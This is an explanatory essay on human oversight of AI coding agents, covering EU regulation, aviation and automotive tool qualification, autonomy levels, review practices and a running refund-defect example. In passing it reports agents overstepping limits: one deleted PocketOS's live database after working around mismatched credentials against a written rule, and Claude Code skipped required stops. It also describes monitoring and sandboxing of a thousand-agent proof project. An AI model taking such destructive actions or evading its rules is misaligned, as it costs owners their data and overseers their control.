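Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. It usually doesn't apply to ordinary coding tools because the Act classifies systems by their intended use. High-risk systems include safety components of certain regulated products and AI for listed purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. Writing software isn't a listed purpose, but monitoring people at work is, so a tool that rates engineers' performance from their code could be high-risk. A program that a coding agent writes can also be high-risk. If a bank uses an agent to build an AI system that scores loan applicants, the scoring system has to meet Article 14 but the agent doesn't.

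The Commission has proposed delaying the date to December 2027 at the latest for the listed purposes, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so any company with a high-risk system should check the current text of the Act. The delay would not affect ordinary coding tools.

The Cyber Resilience Act is more relevant to AI-written code because it covers most software that companies sell in the EU, whether people or AI wrote it. Since September, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. From December 2027, they must also assess security risks, sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, list the main software components, check third-party components with due care, and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period,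 normally at least five years. A company that merges agents' code without reading it will find vulnerabilities hard to fix because nobody there understands the code.

The shop runs its refund program only for itself, so the Act wouldn't normally apply to it. It would apply if the shop sold the program to other retailers to install. The Act's main duties don't cover open-source developers who don't sell their software.

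The revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product and requires manufacturers to compensate people for harm caused by defects, even if the manufacturer was not careless. Suppose an AI agent writes the code for a home heater, and a mistake in the code starts a kitchen fire. The owner has to show that the heater was defective and caused the damage, but not that any engineer was at fault. Proving that an AI wrote the faulty code would not help the manufacturer. Courts can also order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes proof too difficult.

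The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial losses, so the shop couldn't use it to recover the missing 20. The maker of the coding agent is probably not liable to the heater's owner, because the agent isn't part of the heater. The heater's manufacturer could try to recover its costs from the agent's maker, but vendors often limit their liability by contract.

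### Tools that engineers can't fully trust

Aviation and car engineers have long had to decide how much evidence they need before relying on a tool that might make a mistake. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires a team to qualify any tool that eliminates, reduces or automates a required process if nobody verifies the tool's output as the standard demands. Qualifying a tool means collecting evidence that it does its particular job dependably. A companion standard, DO-330, sets out how to do this at five levels.

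A tool's level depends on the harm it could do. A code generator can insert an error into the aircraft's software, so it needs level 1 for the most critical software, which means its makers must work almost as rigorously as the makers of the flight software. A checking tool can miss an error but can't add one, so it needs only level 5, or level 4 if the software is critical and the team relies on the tool to justify skipping other checks.

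Under ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, a team determines a tool's "tool confidence level" (TCL) by first assessing whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce a safety-related error or fail to detect one. If so, the team rates its confidence that it would prevent or catch the error.

| Could the tool cause or miss a safety error? | Confidence in preventing or catching it | Level | Qualification of the tool |
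|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not needed | TCL1 | None |
| Yes | High | TCL1 | None |
| Yes | Medium | TCL2 | Required |
| Yes | Low or unknown | TCL3 | Required, usually with stronger methods |

Both standards therefore let a team use an unqualified tool if the team checks its output well enough. The same approach works for coding agents, even though an agent writes different code on each run, as long as every version goes through the reviews and tests that human-written code would need. Those checks are expensive, so a team that keeps them all saves less than it might expect. An AI reviewer also needs no qualification if the team still performs all the required checks, but it must be qualified if it replaces any of them.

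The hard part is showing that the checks are good enough. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous mistake in one change out of 100. If an independent check catches 99% of these mistakes, one change in 10,000 is dangerous and undetected. If it catches only 39%, the share of silent defects that participants fixed in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 61 changes in 10,000 are. A hurried human review therefore shouldn't give high confidence that a change is safe. The check also has to be independent of the agent, for the same reasons that the shop's own test was useless.

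Qualifying the agent itself is much harder. DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, allowed only deterministic tools to qualify, those that give the same output for the same input. Testing can still put an upper limit on the error rate of a tool whose output varies. If an agent completes 300 randomly chosen tasks without a dangerous error, a team can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1% on tasks of that kind. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free tasks, and the team has to repeat the tests when the vendor changes the model. The team can avoid retesting by keeping the same model version and settings, if the vendor allows it.

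Proofs offer a way around qualifying the agent. A team can qualify the proof checker instead, though people still have to verify the specification.

*Engineering Future Critical CPSs with Trustworthy GenAI Across the Lifecycle* (Bucaioni, Cicchetti and colleagues, 2025) argues for stricter requirements for systems such as self-driving vehicles and industrial robots. It starts from established certification principles, including that every engineering decision must be traceable to a responsible human and checked by experts who weren't involved in the design. It then proposes treating each automated step as a potential loss of control unless someone can formally justify its correctness. This goes further than DO-178C, which accepts reviews and tests as evidence, and it would rule out automating many steps that engineers can check well enough by testing. Applying those two certification principles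 would still have caught the problem in the refund case, where Ana couldn't justify the rule and Ben never checked it.

### Blame without control

A rule that always names a responsible human may only provide someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame, even with little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and its maker.

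The death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 shows how hard it can be to divide blame. An Uber test car was driving itself when it hit Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. The safety driver had been looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but US accident investigators criticised the company for supervising its drivers poorly and for not guarding against the inattention that comes with watching a system that usually works. The driver had some control over the car and failed to use it, but Uber had designed a monitoring job that people do badly.

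How much Ben is to blame depends on similar details. If Ben had six changes to review that day and an hour for each, the unread approval was Ben's fault. If the company expected 100 approvals a day, Ben would have had less than five minutes for each even without a break, and most of the blame belongs to whoever set that number. It also matters whether Ben could have refused to approve a change without being punished for the delay. The kernel's strict rule is easier to defend because contributors can always decide not to submit code, and maintainers can reject code they don't have time to understand.

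People can explain and repair a change without being blamed for it. Carla can fix the refund code without having been at fault, and Ben can explain what happened without necessarily deserving a penalty. People who expect punishment for every defect they approved have a reason to hide what they didn't read, and the team then loses the information it needs to prevent the next defect. A company should still record who approved each change, along with how many changes that person had to review that day and how long each review took.

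## Dividing the work between engineers and tools

Ben approved the refund change without reading it. His approval was the last decision anyone made about the change before its release, and the least informed. By then the agent had chosen the rule, written the code and tested it. A team can make better use of people by deciding in advance which steps an agent does alone and which need a person's decision.

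### Five levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as how far its makers designed it to work without its user's involvement. They name five levels after the role that remains for the user. For the shop's refund change, the levels might look like this:

| Level | Person's role | How the work goes | What the person controls |
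|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The engineer plans and writes the change, and the agent helps when asked | Everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | The engineer writes the refund check while the agent builds the entry form | Can edit the agent's work or take it over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks the manager what the refund rule should be | Gives answers and asks for changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent picks a rule and asks the manager to confirm it | Says yes or no |
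| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything and keeps a log | An emergency off switch |

Whether the refund defect occurs could easily depend on whether the agent works at level 3 or level 4. A level 3 agent might ask whether several refunds on one order may add up to more than its price, and the manager would say no. A level 4 agent might propose to "limit each refund to the price of the order", which sounds sensible, so a busy manager would probably agree. Feng and colleagues warn that approvers may stop paying attention, as many of Anthropic's testers seem to have done.

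Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can still consult its user at every step, so a team doesn't have to give an agent more freedom when a better model comes out. Even a weak agent can work alone if the job is simple and well defined. They also propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' own agents by risk, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

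For most programming jobs, it makes more sense to choose a level of autonomy for each step than a single level for the agent. The shop might let an agent run tests unsupervised, but want it to ask about the refund rule and never touch the live database.

### Setting the boundary in advance

In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) complain that teams leave these choices hidden in prompts and settings. They want teams to write them down as requirements before deployment, in three tiers. An agent may take autonomous actions without asking, may propose advisory actions but must wait for a person's approval, and may never take prohibited actions, whatever its instructions. At the shop, running tests could be autonomous, changing the refund rule advisory, and deleting live orders prohibited.

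The policy should also state when the agent has to stop. Arora and colleagues point out that "keep trying" is itself a requirement, and that leaving out a limit is a common source of runaway behaviour. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had run into mismatched credentials and looked for a way around the problem. A rule to stop and hand such problems back would have covered that case.

Arora and colleagues would rule out an agent altogether if nobody can verify the outcome, or if its actions are irreversible or high-stakes. Taken literally, this rule would keep agents away from most changes to live databases. But writing a script for such a change does no harm until someone runs it, so the rule also works better when applied to individual steps than to whole jobs. Arora and colleagues consulted two senior practitioners and have not yet tested the approach on real projects.

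Some developers write a short set of instructions for each job. One developer quoted in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) drafts a "change contract" that lists the files the agent may edit, the expected behaviour and what the agent must leave alone.

A written limit may still fail if only the agent applies it. *Hedwig* compares a system that enforces limits in software outside the model with Claude Code following written rules. Each made 11 edits for an imaginary cautious developer, and an AI judge decided that four of them needed the developer's attention. Hedwig stopped for all four, and for two others. Claude Code stopped for only two of the four, although its rules explicitly covered the other two. The test was tiny and was run by the team that built Hedwig, but the result fits the PocketOS case, in which the agent broke a written rule.

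Hedwig also relaxes its limits in areas where the developer keeps approving the agent's actions. This reduces interruptions, but people approve many things without reading them, so a long run of approvals may only show that the developer has stopped checking. It would be safer to use test results and later defects to decide when to give an agent more freedom.

### Where developers draw the line

*You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,535 answers from 448 Microsoft developers about where they did and did not want AI in their work. AI models sorted each answer by the most autonomy the developer would give AI, and researchers checked a sample. The sorting used an older five-level scale whose levels don't match the five used by Feng and colleagues.

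In 74% of the answers, developers wanted AI to do, at most, work that a person must approve before it takes effect. Another 10% would let AI go ahead unless someone objected, and 16% accepted full automation. About 8% of the answers fell between two levels and were counted in the lower one, so the share that would not require approval could be as high as 34%.

Developers accepted more AI autonomy in testing, code review and security than in coding, and much less in design, planning, mentoring and communication. Handing over testing and review makes sense for each task separately, but a team that has agents both write and check the code may lose the independence that makes the checks useful.

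Two other patterns make it harder to let risk determine autonomy. Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work, which seems healthy. But developers were more willing to let AI make the decisions when a task was mentally demanding, and errors in those tasks may be the hardest to spot. Individual differences also mattered a lot. The measured factors, including the kind of work, explained about 7% of the variation in the answers, and other differences between developers explained a further 42%. Two engineers at the shop could therefore give the same agent very different freedom over the same payment code, so a team has good reason to agree on a boundary.

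Wu and colleagues point out that the survey asked what autonomy developers would accept, not how much they give the agents they already use. The answers also come from the same 2025 survey as the guidelines that Choudhuri and colleagues later tested, and developers' preferences may have changed since then. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), which also draws on Microsoft developers, lists four recurring demands: explicit limits on an agent's authority, a record of where its output came from, signals of uncertainty, and access to no more than the job requires.

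### Layers of supervision

Stolze and Strässle (2026), in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, describe how five practitioners, mostly in senior roles, have responded to more code than they can review. They spread the supervision over three layers:

1. Preventive guardrails guide the agent before it writes anything. They include specifications, plans and files of project conventions.
2. Executable guardrails test what it wrote. They include tests and linting, a form of static analysis that enforces coding rules.
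3. Human oversight covers what the first two can't, such as whether a design suits the system and whether anyone will be able to maintain it.

The same rule can appear in both of the first two layers. The shop could put "refunds on an order may not exceed its price in total" in the agent's instructions and also enforce it with a check that blocks the merge. The agent may ignore the instruction, but the check still runs. One interviewee wanted every relevant rule enforced by linting. If reviewers keep making the same comment, a team can turn it into a check so that reviewers have more time for questions that software can't settle.

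This moves work to the start of the job. One interviewee estimated that refining the specification now takes two thirds of the time, and that reviewing a change takes three to four times as long as generating it. The interviewee's team has a modern, consistent codebase, and the interviewee doubted that the team's methods would work on old, irregular code. There were only five interviewees, one of whom is also an author of the paper. In an accompanying survey, only 13 of 50 engineers used convention files for their agents, so the full arrangement is probably still uncommon.

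For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025, 12 of them at one company. The developers set limits beforehand, planned with the agent and reviewed the result, but rarely watched it work. Most gave it small, quick tasks, and some found that correcting an agent halfway didn't get it back on track. One preferred to stop the agent, rewrite the instruction and start again.

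These developers used four shortcuts when reviewing. They treated the agent's plan as an account of what it had done, took passing tests as a guarantee of correctness, skimmed for anything odd, and trusted the agent when they didn't know the technology. Reading the plan might well have exposed the shop's faulty rule, but it can't show where an agent departed from its plan. The last shortcut is the most worrying because developers stop checking where they are least likely to notice a mistake by chance. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier.

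### Three questions for each job

How much human attention a change needs depends on three things: how much harm an error could do, whether the team can undo it, and how well someone can check the result. Let *e* be the chance that the change is faulty, *d* the share of faults that checks catch before release, and *H* the cost of a fault that gets through. The expected loss is

*e*(1 − *d*)*H*

The first two questions determine *H*, and the third determines *d*. Suppose 5% of an agent's documentation fixes contain a mistake, and each mistake takes ten minutes to correct later. Without review, corrections take an average of half a minute per fix, so spending five minutes reviewing each fix would take far more time than it saves.

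Now suppose a database change has a 2% chance of destroying data worth 500,000. The expected loss is 10,000, and a check that catches nine faults in ten reduces it to 1,000. A tested backup that limits the damage to 5,000 reduces it to 100 without catching a single fault. Making an error reversible can therefore do more good than looking harder for it. (Averages aren't enough if one loss would close the shop. In that case the team should find a reversible method or leave the job alone.)

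The table applies the three questions to a documentation fix, the refund change and a migration, which is a change to how a live database stores its data.

| | Documentation fix | Refund change | Database migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from an error | A confused reader | A steady loss of money | The loss of every order |
| Undoing it | Takes minutes | Easy for the code, hard for the payments | Needs a tested backup or the old data |
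| Checking it | Easy to read | Good, once someone has written the rule | Good for totals, weaker for what the data mean |
| Who specifies | Whoever reports the mistake | Manager and engineer | The engineer responsible for the data |
| Who writes | Agent | Agent, with tests from someone who hasn't seen its code | Agent, working on a copy |
| Automatic checks | Links work, and no other files changed | Random series of refunds, staff permissions, security scan | Trial run, totals before and after, restoring the backup |
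| What a person decides | Nothing in advance, but reads a sample later | Settles the rule and reads the code that pays out | Reads every statement and chooses when to run it |
| Release | At once | A few staff first, with an alarm on total refunds | In steps, keeping the old data until last |

Documentation fixes usually need only light review, but this should include a check that nothing else changed, because an agent may try to improve code while correcting a sentence. Installation commands need closer review because people and agents copy them without thinking, so a wrong one can do as much damage as faulty code.

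The most valuable human contribution to the refund change comes before any code exists, when the engineer asks the manager whether total refunds on an order may exceed its price, and whether that price includes postage. The answers give the rule *R* + *r* ≤ *P* and a definition of *P*. Somebody then writes tests from the rule, including one that makes two refunds at the same moment. During the first stage of release, the team should count second refunds rather than days, because only second refunds can expose the defect.

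For the migration, suppose the shop stores one refund total per order and wants to record each refund separately. It can do this in five steps:

1. An engineer adds an empty table for individual refunds. The program keeps using the old totals.
2. The program starts recording each new refund in both places.
3. A script copies each earlier total into the new table as a single opening entry, and a check compares the two places for every order.
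4. The program starts reading from the new table.
5. Some weeks later, an engineer deletes the old totals.

The agent can write the code for every step, but it never gets a password that can change the live database. The shop can go back until step 5, so the decision that needs the most care comes when the new table has already worked for weeks. One of Stolze and Strässle's interviewees similarly said that a database migration requires precise understanding of every statement, while a short-lived prototype may not require anybody to understand its code.

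This procedure is based on argument and practitioners' accounts rather than a trial. Its least reliable input is *e*, because few teams know how often their agents' changes are faulty. A team can start with a pessimistic estimate and lower it as data comes in for each kind of job.

### A thousand agents on one proof

Much larger projects can work the same way if machines can check the results. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which one agent led 999 others in writing a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a statement about whole numbers that mathematicians first proved in the 1990s. People supplied 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, along with the definitions, a one-sentence outline of the proof and 47 proved results from an earlier project. They gave no further guidance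 on the mathematics or on how to organise the work, though the system automatically reminded the lead agent 19 times how much time was left.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox, without internet access, and edited its own branch, a separate copy of the shared files. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. When an agent submitted a proof to the main copy, a grading program checked it. A classifier examined every command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards.

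The team of a thousand agents finished in 28.7 hours. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the earlier project, in which dozens of agents worked for 11 days and produced 13 million lines. The new proof is a seventh as long and required a third as much generated text. The comparison is uneven because the larger team had a newer model, a list of milestones and some of the earlier results. Still, the project shows that a thousand agents can finish a long job together without a person directing them.

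The new proof has nearly 1.9 million lines, a seventh of 13 million, and one person reading 200 lines an hour would need more than four years to finish it. Nobody has to read it all, because the checker checks every piece and doesn't share the agents' mistakes. Melo warns that agents with the same underlying model may all overlook the same error, so in ordinary software a thousand agents could accept the shop's faulty refund rule. The proof's final statement had also been fixed for centuries, whereas a company's requirements change while people are working on them.

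Coordination is another limit. In the earlier project, Claude's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of what others had done. A platform that recorded the dependencies between statements solved this. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools with clear inputs and outputs, but struggle as long-lived equals with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. A team that wants to use many agents should therefore give each one a separate piece of work and a check that it can't alter.

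### Speed and stability

In early 2025, METR ran the best-known trial of how AI affects programming speed. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on projects they knew well, and METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. Those tasks took 19% longer, yet the developers believed that AI had made them faster. The trial is weak evidence of how current agents affect speed, but it remains a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of the time they save.

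METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, instead estimated that developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, though both ranges of uncertainty included no effect. METR considered the figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some stayed out of the study, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Those may well have been the tasks where AI helped most, so the true gain was probably larger.

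Faster coding doesn't necessarily speed up delivery by the same amount. Suppose a change takes ten hours: three to write, two to review, and five for everything else. An agent that cuts the writing to one hour saves two hours. But if review then takes four hours instead of two, the change still takes ten hours.

Studies of whole organisations do find more output. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite one in which organisations that used Cursor's agent merged 26% more changes than those that didn't. The 2025 Google Cloud survey linked greater use of AI with faster but less stable delivery, with more failed releases and rework. Stolze and Strässle cite a study of 302,600 AI-written commits in which quality problems persisted and accumulated. The *Echoes of AI* trial, by contrast, found no clear slowdown in later changes.

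These results can all be true if the effect depends on what surrounds the agent, and the Google Cloud report describes AI as a multiplier of the abilities a team already has. One of Stolze and Strässle's interviewees described a team that generated more than it could check. AI-written changes accumulated for months, which would have looked very productive in a count of merged changes, but the team eventually had to throw away a substantial feature and rewrite it.

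### Merging code that nobody has read

Some developers think people should stop reading most code. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed would treat the source code as a "complete black box". People would take full responsibility for the tests, and the AI would write whatever code passes them, starting over when requirements changed. This is more reasonable than it may sound, because reviewers miss many silent defects, and approving a skimmed change misleads everyone who later relies on that approval. Time spent improving a test also protects every future version of the code, not just the one under review.

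Another developer in the same study reads and approves every line. This developer's colleagues rely on somebody knowing exactly what the code does when they decide how systems fit together. An interviewee of Stolze and Strässle described the alternative as code that is "functionally correct, but nobody understands why". A team with such code can't easily repair a fault, explain it to a customer or judge whether a new feature will break something.

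The first developer acknowledges that the proposal depends on tests that capture everything people want, but tests rarely do. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, most of the agents' working code was insecure because nobody had asked for the missing protection. Each full rewrite can also change any behaviour that no test covers. The shop's new program might pass every refund test but round the tax differently.

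The case for reading every line also rests on a weak assumption, that people who read code understand it. A policy that requires more reading than the staff have time for produces approvals like Ben's. The better rule follows from the three questions. A team can reasonably merge unread code if mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, or if independent checks cover nearly everything that matters, as in the Fermat proof. Payment code meets neither condition at most companies, so somebody should read the part that decides who gets paid.

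Another of Stolze and Strässle's interviewees described a position between the two, called operational explainability. Nobody has to know every line, as long as someone can work out what the system did when something goes wrong. If the shop's program logged the price, the amount already refunded and the new claim for every payment, an engineer would see a price of 100, a refund of 60 and a new claim for 60, and find the fault in minutes. The log wouldn't prevent the first loss, but it would spare Carla the days of work it took to understand code that nobody had read.
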